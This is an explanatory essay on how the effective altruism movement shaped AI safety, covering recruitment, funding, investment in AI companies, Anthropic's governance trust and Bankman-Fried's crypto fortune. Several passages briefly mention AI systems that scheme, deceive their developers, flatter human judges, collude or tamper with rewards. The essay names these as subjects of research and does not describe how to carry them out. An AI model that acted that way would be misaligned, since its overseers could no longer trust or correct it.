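Career advice reaches people who know little about the movement. Hilton, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, says that 80,000 Hours aimed its long profile of AI risk at readers who had spent some time on its website but were otherwise new to effective altruism. Its job board then directs them to openings, and Ahmed noticed that the AI listings had spread from OpenAI and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, to Microsoft and the British government. The pitch was that AI safety met the movement's usual criteria of being important, tractable and neglected, the last because everybody was working on ethics and nobody on existential risk. Ahmed thinks so much money has arrived since then that AI safety is no longer neglected.

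People earn status on the forums by writing. Anyone can post on LessWrong, but the AI Alignment Forum admits only people whom existing members trust. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the forum's moderators don't consider a job in alignment enough for admission, and suggest producing lots of great alignment work and posting it to LessWrong. A newcomer without a degree can therefore rise quickly if existing members like their work. Ideas also spread quickly, because others start building on a post long before a journal could have reviewed it.

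Forecasting expresses worries about AI as numbers that other people can use. Karnofsky's 10% estimate for transformative AI helped to justify hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. Forecasts also draw people into AI work, since a student who expects human-level AI in three years has a good reason not to start a six-year PhD. Ahmed observes that the community has its own polling organisations, which tell journalists and officials what percentage of the public believes AI will kill everyone.

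The people who use these numbers often have doubts about them. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy's staff thought neither expert surveys nor extrapolation could reliably anticipate breakthroughs. One interviewee called the expected values in longtermist arguments "kind of like magic numbers". In 2024, Ahmed wondered what people who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when the time was up, which would be 2027 at the earliest.

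Newcomers read much of the same work and then add their own. Ahmed found that many had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or physics, and had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Much of their own writing appears as preprints or forum posts. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. One replied, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The ideas have still entered universities, partly through funding. Ahmed points to a pool of about $20 million in grants from the US National Science Foundation.

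Prize competitions are open to people with no credentials or contacts. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to find out what an AI believes rather than what its human judges would like to hear. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to the wiki EA Crux Project, but nobody won the $50,000 and $100,000 prizes for a solution. That comes to about $1,400 per proposal, which is a cheap way to get people thinking about a problem and to spot the talented ones. A competition also spreads the organisers' view of the problem, because entrants have to accept that view to compete.

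### What the study can and cannot show

The study is good evidence of how the community keeps itself going. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why the work would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. It grew even after FTX went bankrupt, so it did not depend on Bankman-Fried's money.

The study by Ahmed and colleagues is weaker evidence about influence. They started from a movement funder and a movement website, so naturally they found people connected to the movement. Their method can't measure what share of all AI safety researchers belong to this community, and they did not examine rival groups in depth. They say the community is sure to have a continuing say in debates about AI because its members are spread across companies, universities and policy organisations. That is plausible, but members could take part in debates without changing the decisions. Measuring influence would require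 comparing decisions that members took part in with similar decisions that they didn't.

Tech Policy Press' later essay *Contesting AI Safety* is less careful, citing the study as evidence of a culture that "drives much of today's research". The essay also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, decades before the movement began, that machines might come to dominate people. Frazier's *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024) reaches the more cautious conclusion stated in its title.

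The study also appeared in a sympathetic venue, a special issue on AI and power whose editors wanted to publish critical papers that had struggled to get published elsewhere. Some earlier reviewers had called such papers too negative or too sweeping, which the editors took as pressure not to criticise the field. The contributors reviewed one another's work, as the people criticised in the study mostly do.

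### From student group to job

The route into AI work often starts at university. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, where students chatted about their careers. A member who becomes worried about AI may turn to 80,000 Hours for advice and then apply for a paid fellowship.

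The best-known fellowship is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which matches early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years and that MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Fellows leave with a research project and, just as usefully, people who will vouch for them.

The last step is getting a job. AI companies have the most advanced models and pay best. The median pay of OpenAI's technical staff is about five times the average computer science PhD stipend. Nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research offer more freedom to choose and publish research. Other fellowships place people in government offices.

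Donors close to the movement fund much of this route, including MATS and many of the nonprofits that hire its graduates. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI".

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% said they were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, to nearly 90%, if all of them were. Even a high share would not show how much MATS changed anyone's career, since it selects people who already want to do this work.

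Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published on LessWrong, estimates that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy. His estimate for 2022 was about 400. He counts staff organisation by organisation, so he will miss many academics who work on related problems without calling their work AI safety.

Some insiders think the route produces too many recruiters. *Now what?*, a post on LessWrong, describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which someone who brings two similar people into the field doubles their impact. If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would do the research.

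### Two careers

Karnofsky, who had once criticized the Singularity Institute, a group that feared advanced AI, entered the AI industry near the top. After GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, he spent part of 2024 at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, and joined Anthropic in early 2025 to work on its preparations for the risks of more powerful models. He already knew the industry well. He had sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

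While Leopold Aschenbrenner was a student at Columbia, Oxford's Global Priorities Institute published his paper on existential risk and economic growth. In 2022 he joined the FTX Future Fund, where he helped give away Bankman-Fried's money until the exchange collapsed that November. He then worked at OpenAI, on a team researching how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company fired him in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that he had angered managers by warning the board about poor security.

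Two months later Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that the American government would have to get involved. He also started an investment firm of the same name, backed by Patrick Collison and others. By the summer of 2025 the firm managed more than $1.5 billion.

Both men took a belief about how soon powerful AI would arrive from one kind of job to another. That belief gives a grantmaker a reason to fund safety research and an investor a reason to buy shares in companies that will profit from AI. Their careers are unusual, though, so they are weak evidence about the typical MATS graduate.

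### Is the field too insular?

The usual complaint is that the same few people fund the work, do it, judge it and go to each other's parties. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, is one of Transformer's examples. It has hired from AI companies, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, and it began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. That centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, later became head of safety at a US government AI centre, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer found that people generally seemed to handle such ties in good faith, but thought they at least create the appearance of a conflict of interest. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

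The more serious worry is that friends don't criticise each other's work enough. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts to teach apes language about fifty years ago. Researchers who badly wanted apes to talk tended to see language in the apes' gestures. The paper suggests that people who already fear AI may over-interpret its behaviour in the same way, especially when the same few people write most of the papers.

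People inside the field have made similar complaints. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked AI safety experts what mistakes their community had made, and insularity was a recurring answer.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure how well alignment papers are checked. None of the ten papers in the pilot sample cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. This evidence is thin because one person coded all ten papers, there was no comparison group from the rest of machine learning, and a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself.

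Defenders of the field reply that insularity saves time. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time when new models arrive so often, and it is much easier to vet a colleague than a stranger. Ordinary peer review in computer science also works poorly, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do their reviews. These are good reasons to publish quickly, but not to avoid outside criticism afterwards, which a preprint can get as easily as a journal article can.

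A better reply is that the field has outgrown the movement. Academics shunned alignment for years, so the people who cared about it had to build their own institutions, but it is now a very popular subject in computer science departments. Ahmed found that not everyone she interviewed identified as an effective altruist or believed in longtermism, and that later arrivals had other reasons for joining. Conference papers also suggest that the field is much larger than McAleese's 600 technical researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found 9,634 authors whose papers at twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025 used the vocabulary of safety but not of ethics. Most wrote only one such paper, and the vocabulary is broad, but it is hard to believe that more than a small fraction came through the movement.

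The two sides are partly talking about different groups. Thousands of people now publish on AI safety, but a much smaller group still decides where most of the philanthropic money goes.

### The split from AI ethics

AI ethics is research and advocacy about harms that AI already causes. Classic cases include hiring software that learns from the CVs of white men and face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person. People were working on these problems well before the movement's version of AI safety became prominent, and some of them resent its success. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, the AI researcher Gebru (2022) argues that the movement now drives AI's research agenda and has created a race to build harmful systems. Other critics trace the ambition to build AGI to a wider group of utopian ideologies.

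According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers complain that speculation about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. Safety researchers and engineers, they write, complain that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for anyone to know how to build a model differently.

In principle the two could be one field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the view that any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, which would include a study of wrongful arrests involving AI. They find that this view conflicts with how many safety researchers describe their field, mainly in terms of catastrophe.

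AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If two groups of about equal size mixed at random, about 50% of collaborations would stay within a group.

That figure probably overstates the split between the two fields. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had used keywords from both. Roytburg and Miller's percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network fit together exactly if there are only two kinds of author, so their calculation seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to one field.

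Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration arises because a few people have a great many co-authors. There is clearer evidence of a gap in the share of safety and ethics pairs connected within five co-authorship steps, which is 16.9%, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random.

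*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the topics of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 AI safety papers, which came from an earlier review, 35 organisations and some individual researchers. Only the ethics papers deal much with the environment, the use of algorithms to manage workers or people's ability to appeal against automated decisions. Only the safety papers deal much with AI agents that improve themselves or collude, or with outsiders who tamper with the rewards an agent learns from.

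AI ethics and AI safety researchers both worry about unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and systems that nobody can explain, but they often want different things from a solution. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that helps someone refused a loan challenge the decision, while a safety researcher may want to look inside the model to see whether it is deceiving its developers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the abstracts of safety papers have become more like those of ethics papers, while ethics papers have not moved towards safety in the same way. This could mean that safety researchers are taking more interest in present harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that it could also mean that more scientists are using AI to write and their papers are starting to sound alike.

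## How did effective altruist donors and investors help build AI companies?

Some donors who feared advanced AI also helped fund its development. They put money into DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic while each was young, hoping that an owner or board member who took the danger seriously could make the company more careful.

### DeepMind

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who argued with Holden Karnofsky about AI in 2011, was a sceptic until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky in an airport restaurant in San Francisco, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. Tallinn, who had made a fortune from Skype, went on to invest more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups. He backed AI companies because he thought their technology was a threat, and said he wanted "to displace money that doesn’t care". If somebody was going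 to fund these companies anyway, he preferred an investor who would bring up safety.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Peter Thiel, who invested before Tallinn, was its first major backer. Hassabis and Legg met him through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran, so the people warning about AI helped DeepMind find funding. Thiel also gave money to the institute, but he had another motive for investing in DeepMind. He complained that progress had stalled almost everywhere except in computing, and his firm, Founders Fund, looked for start-ups attempting something drastic. Elon Musk also bought shares, and said in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on the technology rather than earn a return.

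Tallinn's investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also served as a director, according to LCFI's short biography, *Jaan Tallinn*. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million or so, which made Tallinn's stake worth about £4 million. The stake was too small to stop the sale, after which he could no longer argue for safety as a director and had no formal say in a company that became one of the most important in AI.

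### OpenAI and the $30 million grant

Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. Tallinn offered to support its safety research and met its staff regularly, but in the end he contributed no money. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, in three yearly payments of $10 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant was about an eleventh of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk up to 2023.

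Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains the reasoning behind its grant. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing that Karnofsky and one other director oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy received no shares and expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what OpenAI did with the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

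This was a typical hits-based grant. Open Philanthropy thought that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would probably have far more influence in that case than groups that only studied the risks. OpenAI and DeepMind, which Google already owned, were the only two organisations it knew of that were trying to build such AI, employed top researchers and were advancing the field. Open Philanthropy correctly predicted OpenAI's importance more than five years before ChatGPT came out.

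Open Philanthropy was less sure that it and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI had at first promised to distribute AI as broadly as possible, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had moved towards this view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected some later.

Open Philanthropy disclosed on the page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also said that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on its technical advisers' views, so at least two of those advisers worked for an organisation they were in a position to recommend. Open Philanthropy did talk to other AI labs and safety groups before deciding, and in such a small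 field it would have struggled to find good advisers who knew nobody involved. Still, outsiders could take these relationships into account only because Open Philanthropy had listed them, a practice it ended five months later.

Open Philanthropy planned to ask after three years whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, but outsiders still can't tell. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, a commenter points out that the effect of any one director is hard to establish. The thread also includes a recollection that Altman wasn't selling a seat to close a deal and would have been relaxed about a refusal. If that is accurate, the money may have mattered less to OpenAI than its size suggests. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, more than thirty times the grant.

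### Anthropic and its first investors

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed forward the large language models that became ChatGPT. He and several colleagues then left, partly because they thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor. In 2021 seven of them founded Anthropic, with Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president.

The Amodeis already knew the movement's main AI funders well. They had close ties to Karnofsky, and Tallinn had met Dario through MIRI. Semafor describes both Tallinn and Dario as believers in effective altruism, though the personal ties are much better documented than Dario's opinions.

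Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. In May, Anthropic (2021) announced that Tallinn had led its $124 million Series A, a young company's first large round of investment. Dustin Moskovitz, former Google head Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder close to the movement, also invested. Anthropic expected to focus on research at first, and planned to spend the money on large experiments in making AI systems easier to steer and understand. These investors got shares, which Open Philanthropy had not received from OpenAI.

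Tallinn had mixed feelings about it. He liked having a company focused on safety, but he also thought that "this is proliferation", because one more competitor could speed everyone up. Instead of taking a board seat himself, he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, the former director of MIRI, who had moved to Open Philanthropy, because he wanted a director who shared his worries. Moskovitz became a board observer, who could attend meetings but not vote. The next round, in 2022, was much larger, and Anthropic named Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX as the round's lead investor.

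### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Its founders thought this was too weak. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law allows directors to consider the public but makes them answerable only to shareholders. Anthropic therefore set up a trust with five seats for people who own no shares in the company, and gave them the power to choose directors.

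The company set out the full arrangement in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed that October before selling shares to the public. There are five kinds of voting or non-voting stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes, including those for the other directors |
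| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few limited matters |
| A | Ordinary investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mostly business partners | No vote, except where the law requires one |

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the founders can decide who gets the other three. Neither the trust's stock nor the founders' special share pays its holder anything.

The trust has not always used its power in full. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, describes the board as it stood in early October. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis head Vas Narasimhan and, by process of elimination, former Trump White House official Chris Liddell. The fourth had been empty since May. The other directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Because the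 chief executive normally had the casting vote, Dario Amodei could have settled a tie between the trust's three directors and the other three for about five months.

Anthropic's filing describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names the four who were serving that month:

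- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank
- Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist known for work showing that the universe's expansion is accelerating

None of them is primarily an AI safety researcher. The original trustees, whom Anthropic announced in 2023, were much closer to effective altruism. They included Christiano; Zach Robinson, then head of the American charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism; and Kanika Bahl, whose charity Evidence Action has received money on GiveWell's recommendation. Of that group, only Shah, who once worked at GiveWell, is still a trustee. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), writing as outside lawyers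 to the company, called the trustees experts in AI and ethics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust now looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair. Bernanke knows a great deal about keeping an institution steady in a crisis, but he would have to rely on others to tell him whether a model was deceiving its developers.

The trustees are supposed to be independent of management, and Anthropic (2026) stressed this when it announced Bernanke's appointment in July. The next month another trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests he acted improperly, but a trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker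 (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that this could protect the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

Choosing directors also gives the trust only indirect control over what the company does. The trust gets advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and advises on major decisions. But Frazier found no explicit rule in the filing that a dangerous release must go to the board. To block one, the trust might have to replace directors and hope the new ones acted in time.

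Shareholders may also be able to bypass the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the filing, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details. Anthropic still had not published the trust agreement by early October 2026. Mowshowitz concludes from his reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Outside investors can't do this on their own, so the trust is a stronger check on Wall Street than on Anthropic itself.

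Its power should grow as the founders leave. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, their special share disappears once most of them have gone, and the directors then start serving staggered three-year terms. That makes taking over the board slower.

### Founders who promise their shares

Money also flows from entrepreneurs to charities. Founders Pledge, a charity that started in London in 2015, asks entrepreneurs to make a legally binding promise to give away part of what they personally earn when they sell their company. Its researchers recommend charities using methods much like GiveWell's.

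Founders can easily make the promise to Founders Pledge early on, when their shares are worth little and nobody can sell them. If 100 founders each promise 5% of their proceeds, 95 of them earn nothing, and the other five earn $40 million each, charities get $10 million. A fundraiser who waited until the five were rich would be competing with everybody else who wanted their money, and some of the five would have thought of other uses for it. Founders Pledge has no say in how the companies behave, so its approach can work even if investors have no influence.

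A few small venture funds try to both earn a return and reduce the risks from AI. Juniper Ventures and Mythos Ventures both backed Goodfire, which builds tools for looking inside AI models. Other start-ups sell ways to test models or protect them from attack. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, launched the Safe AI Fund in 2025 to invest $100,000 at a time in very young companies.

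This is a less risky bet than Tallinn's, because such companies mostly don't train the most powerful models. But they have to find customers, who will pay more readily for a tool that stops a chatbot from embarrassing them this year than for research on a catastrophe that may never come. Some of the tools help developers understand a model better, which can also help them make it more capable.

### Does investing make AI safer?

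Investors who fear AI may still fund a company that builds it because they expect a careful company to make its rivals more careful, they expect a say in how it is run, and they can give away whatever they earn.

There is some evidence that good practices spread between AI companies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy of applying stricter safeguards to models with more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. Governments were also asking for such policies, so it's hard to know how much credit Anthropic deserves.

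Restraint has spread less well. According to Singh in *Anthropic*, Anthropic's founders kept their chatbot, Claude, from the public because they feared starting a race, which OpenAI then started with ChatGPT. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in work on the most powerful systems. Anthropic didn't sign, and Jack Clark, one of its founders, said it never signs petitions. By 2026, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic was willing to slow down only if the whole industry did. That position could help bring about a common rule, but it gives rivals no example of restraint to follow.

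Effective altruists fared worse with board seats. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year and was among the directors who removed Altman in November 2023. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but staff and investors wanted him back, and he returned within days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left. At Anthropic, Muehlhauser gave up his seat in 2024. Neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz had a vote on the board, and in October 2026 the Amodeis were the only directors who came from the AI safety community.

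The early investors may have had influence that a list of directors doesn't show. Founders often listen to their first backers, and Anthropic was still designing its trust when Tallinn invested. But nobody has published an example of any of the three companies changing a decision because one of these investors objected.

The argument about returns is the strongest. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna could have sold their Anthropic shares for billions of dollars, but they had moved the whole stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) reposted on LessWrong. Their spokesman would not name the non-profit. Other owners are less committed. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s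 founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable.

Investors who plan to give their entire stake to charity still have a reason to want the company to grow. If the shares double in value, so does the money for malaria prevention or AI safety research, and that may make it easier for these investors to believe that theirs is one of the good AI companies.

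### The charge that the money sped up the race

Tallinn himself raised the main objection to these investments, which is that a new AI company makes its competitors move faster, whatever its founders intend. Anthropic also started with some of OpenAI's most capable people.

Whether Tallinn's money caused much of this depends on how easily the companies could have replaced it. If another investor would have offered the same terms, Tallinn did little harm but had little leverage, because a founder who disliked his advice could have taken that investor's money instead. He had leverage if nobody else would have invested, but then he was also partly responsible for the company's existence. "Displacing money that doesn't care" works best when founders could find other money but would rather have his.

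DeepMind could probably have raised Tallinn's money elsewhere, since he invested after Thiel and held only 1%. Anthropic is harder to judge. It had raised $141 billion by the autumn of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and the Series A was less than a thousandth of that. But the Series A came when Anthropic had no product and was promising mainly research. Amodei's record at OpenAI would surely have attracted other investors, though they might have wanted a product much sooner. OpenAI had several other rich donors in 2017, so Open Philanthropy's grant money probably changed its speed only slightly. But having Open Philanthropy as a partner may have made OpenAI look like a respectable place to work for people worried about AI.

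The other objection is about conflicts of interest. By 2021 Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety research, while his wife and brother-in-law ran Anthropic. Moskovitz, whose money Karnofsky gave away, owned part of Anthropic, and Muehlhauser, who worked for Karnofsky, sat on its board. Many of the researchers who might have criticised Anthropic depended on Open Philanthropy for grants. This doesn't show that anyone held back, and plenty of people in the field have criticised Anthropic in public. But a researcher who thought the company should not exist had good reason to wonder whether saying so in a grant application would hurt their chances.

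### What the investors say now

By 2023, Tallinn had decided that his strategy was a mistake. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor. He was disappointed that the companies he had funded would not sign the pause letter, and said that people who worried in private were avoiding any public step that would address the problem. He still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that anyone, including Anthropic, should be doing such dangerous work. He wanted governments to limit the computing power developers could use to train new models.

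He has since become more alarmed. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, he told the BBC in December 2026 that he expected extinction within a few years if people failed to keep AI under control. He called for a halt to training but would let people keep using existing models. He said the Trump administration had taken a step in the right direction by stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

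On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should all slow down. He does not say that he regrets investing.

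## Why did crypto become a major source of the movement's money?

Sam Bankman-Fried, who led Anthropic's second funding round, made his fortune in crypto, the trade in digital currencies such as bitcoin and ether. These currencies run on ledgers shared between many computers instead of through banks. He said he had gone into business to give the profits away. In early 2022, his foundation's staff thought they might be able to give away as much as $1 billion that year. By comparison, Open Philanthropy directed about $650 million in 2024.

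### From a trading desk to crypto

Bankman-Fried was a physics student at MIT when he met William MacAskill in 2013. MacAskill persuaded him that he could do the most good by earning to give in finance, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. He interned that summer at Jane Street, a trading firm, returned full-time after graduating in 2014, and donated about half his salary. Trading firms suited earning to give because they pay mathematically gifted graduates very well without the years of training that medicine and law require.

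The same reasoning can also lead a trader to quit a good job. Donors have less reason to be cautious than people who spend their money on themselves, because a donor's second million dollars can save about as many lives as the first, whereas a second million improves the spender's own life much less. Suppose a trader can either donate a certain $5 million over ten years or start a company with a 5% chance of yielding $1 billion for charity. The company's expected value is $50 million, ten times as much, although it will probably yield nothing.

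Bankman-Fried left Jane Street in September 2017 and worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism. That autumn he and Tara Mac Aulay, who had been the Centre's chief executive, started a crypto trading firm, Alameda Research, in Berkeley. They planned to donate half its profits. Naia Bouscal, an early software engineer there, told TIME that almost all the first employees were effective altruists and had joined for that reason.

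Donors in the movement also supplied the capital. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm ether worth $110 million. People who knew the firm thought that without these donors it would have needed months to raise close to that much, and would never have got such good terms.

### How Alameda made money

Alameda began with arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is dear. In the winter of 2017–18 a bitcoin cost noticeably more in Japan than in the United States. Suppose the American price was $10,000 and the Japanese price, in yen, was equivalent to $11,000. The trade then went like this:

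1. Buy 100 bitcoins on an American exchange for $1 million.
2. Send them to an account on a Japanese exchange, which takes perhaps an hour.
3. Sell them there for yen worth $1.1 million.
4. Change the yen into dollars, wire the dollars back to America and start again.

Each round trip would earn $100,000, less fees and the cost of changing money. The trader doesn't need to predict bitcoin's price, only to finish before it moves much. Gaps like this normally close fast because traders who exploit them push the two prices together. This one stayed open for weeks because the last step, wiring money between countries, was slow and many banks avoided crypto business.

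The loans mattered so much because each dollar could make the trip only about once a day, so a firm's profit depended on how much money it had. In January 2018 Alameda was moving up to $25 million a day, which would bring in $2.5 million daily at the hypothetical prices above. A firm that had spent three months looking for investors would have missed most of the opportunity.

The trade also requires careful bookkeeping, because at any moment a firm like Alameda has money spread across several exchanges, banks and pending transfers.

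### The 2018 walkout

Bouscal told TIME that by the spring of 2018 Alameda had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. Bankman-Fried kept pushing for more trades and transfers, and did not separate the money for trading from the money for running the company.

In early April four executives called Sam Bankman-Fried to a meeting and offered to buy him out of Alameda Research if he would resign. In a document they had prepared, they accused him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of not telling investors when the firm did badly. They also claimed that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". Some colleagues believed he had agreed to own 40% of the firm but then registered himself as its only owner. Three former employees told TIME that he had inappropriate romantic relationships with subordinates.

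Bankman-Fried listened in silence and left. The next day he refused to step down, so the four managers resigned, and about half of the 30 employees left too.

Mac Aulay and others took their complaints to MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, according to four people who knew of the conversations. Bouscal had the impression that MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side. Bankman-Fried sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose trustees considered the allegations in 2018 and took no action, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*. He left the board in 2019. When TIME asked why, the Centre did not explain.

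Most of this comes from people on one side of a bitter quarrel, many of them anonymous. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to give TIME their version during an independent investigation. Still, TIME's reporters saw the document and emails from the period, and it is unusual for half of a profitable young firm to quit at the same time. But nobody warned of a specific crime, and prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019, after these people had left. The movement's leaders heard that a major donor kept bad books and could not be trusted. They could have tested the complaint about the books by asking to see Alameda's accounts.

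### From trader to exchange

Bankman-Fried moved to Hong Kong and rebuilt Alameda with a few loyal colleagues, including Caroline Ellison, who later ran it. In the spring of 2019 he opened an exchange, FTX. An exchange takes a fee on every trade, whether the customer gains or loses, while Alameda had to keep finding new price gaps as the old ones closed. FTX specialised in derivatives, contracts whose value follows the price of a coin. Customers could use them to bet with far more money than they had put down.

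A new exchange has trouble attracting traders because there are few people to trade with. FTX had Alameda, which could offer to buy and sell at all hours. But Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, which held customers' deposits, and Alameda, which gambled on the same market. He later went to prison for a fraud that consisted largely of letting Alameda spend those deposits.

Crypto prices and trading soared in 2020 and 2021. Large investors such as Sequoia Capital and SoftBank bought shares in FTX, valuing it at $32 billion at its peak, according to *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Bankman-Fried, not yet thirty, was worth more than $10 billion, nearly all of it in companies he controlled and coins whose prices those companies helped set.

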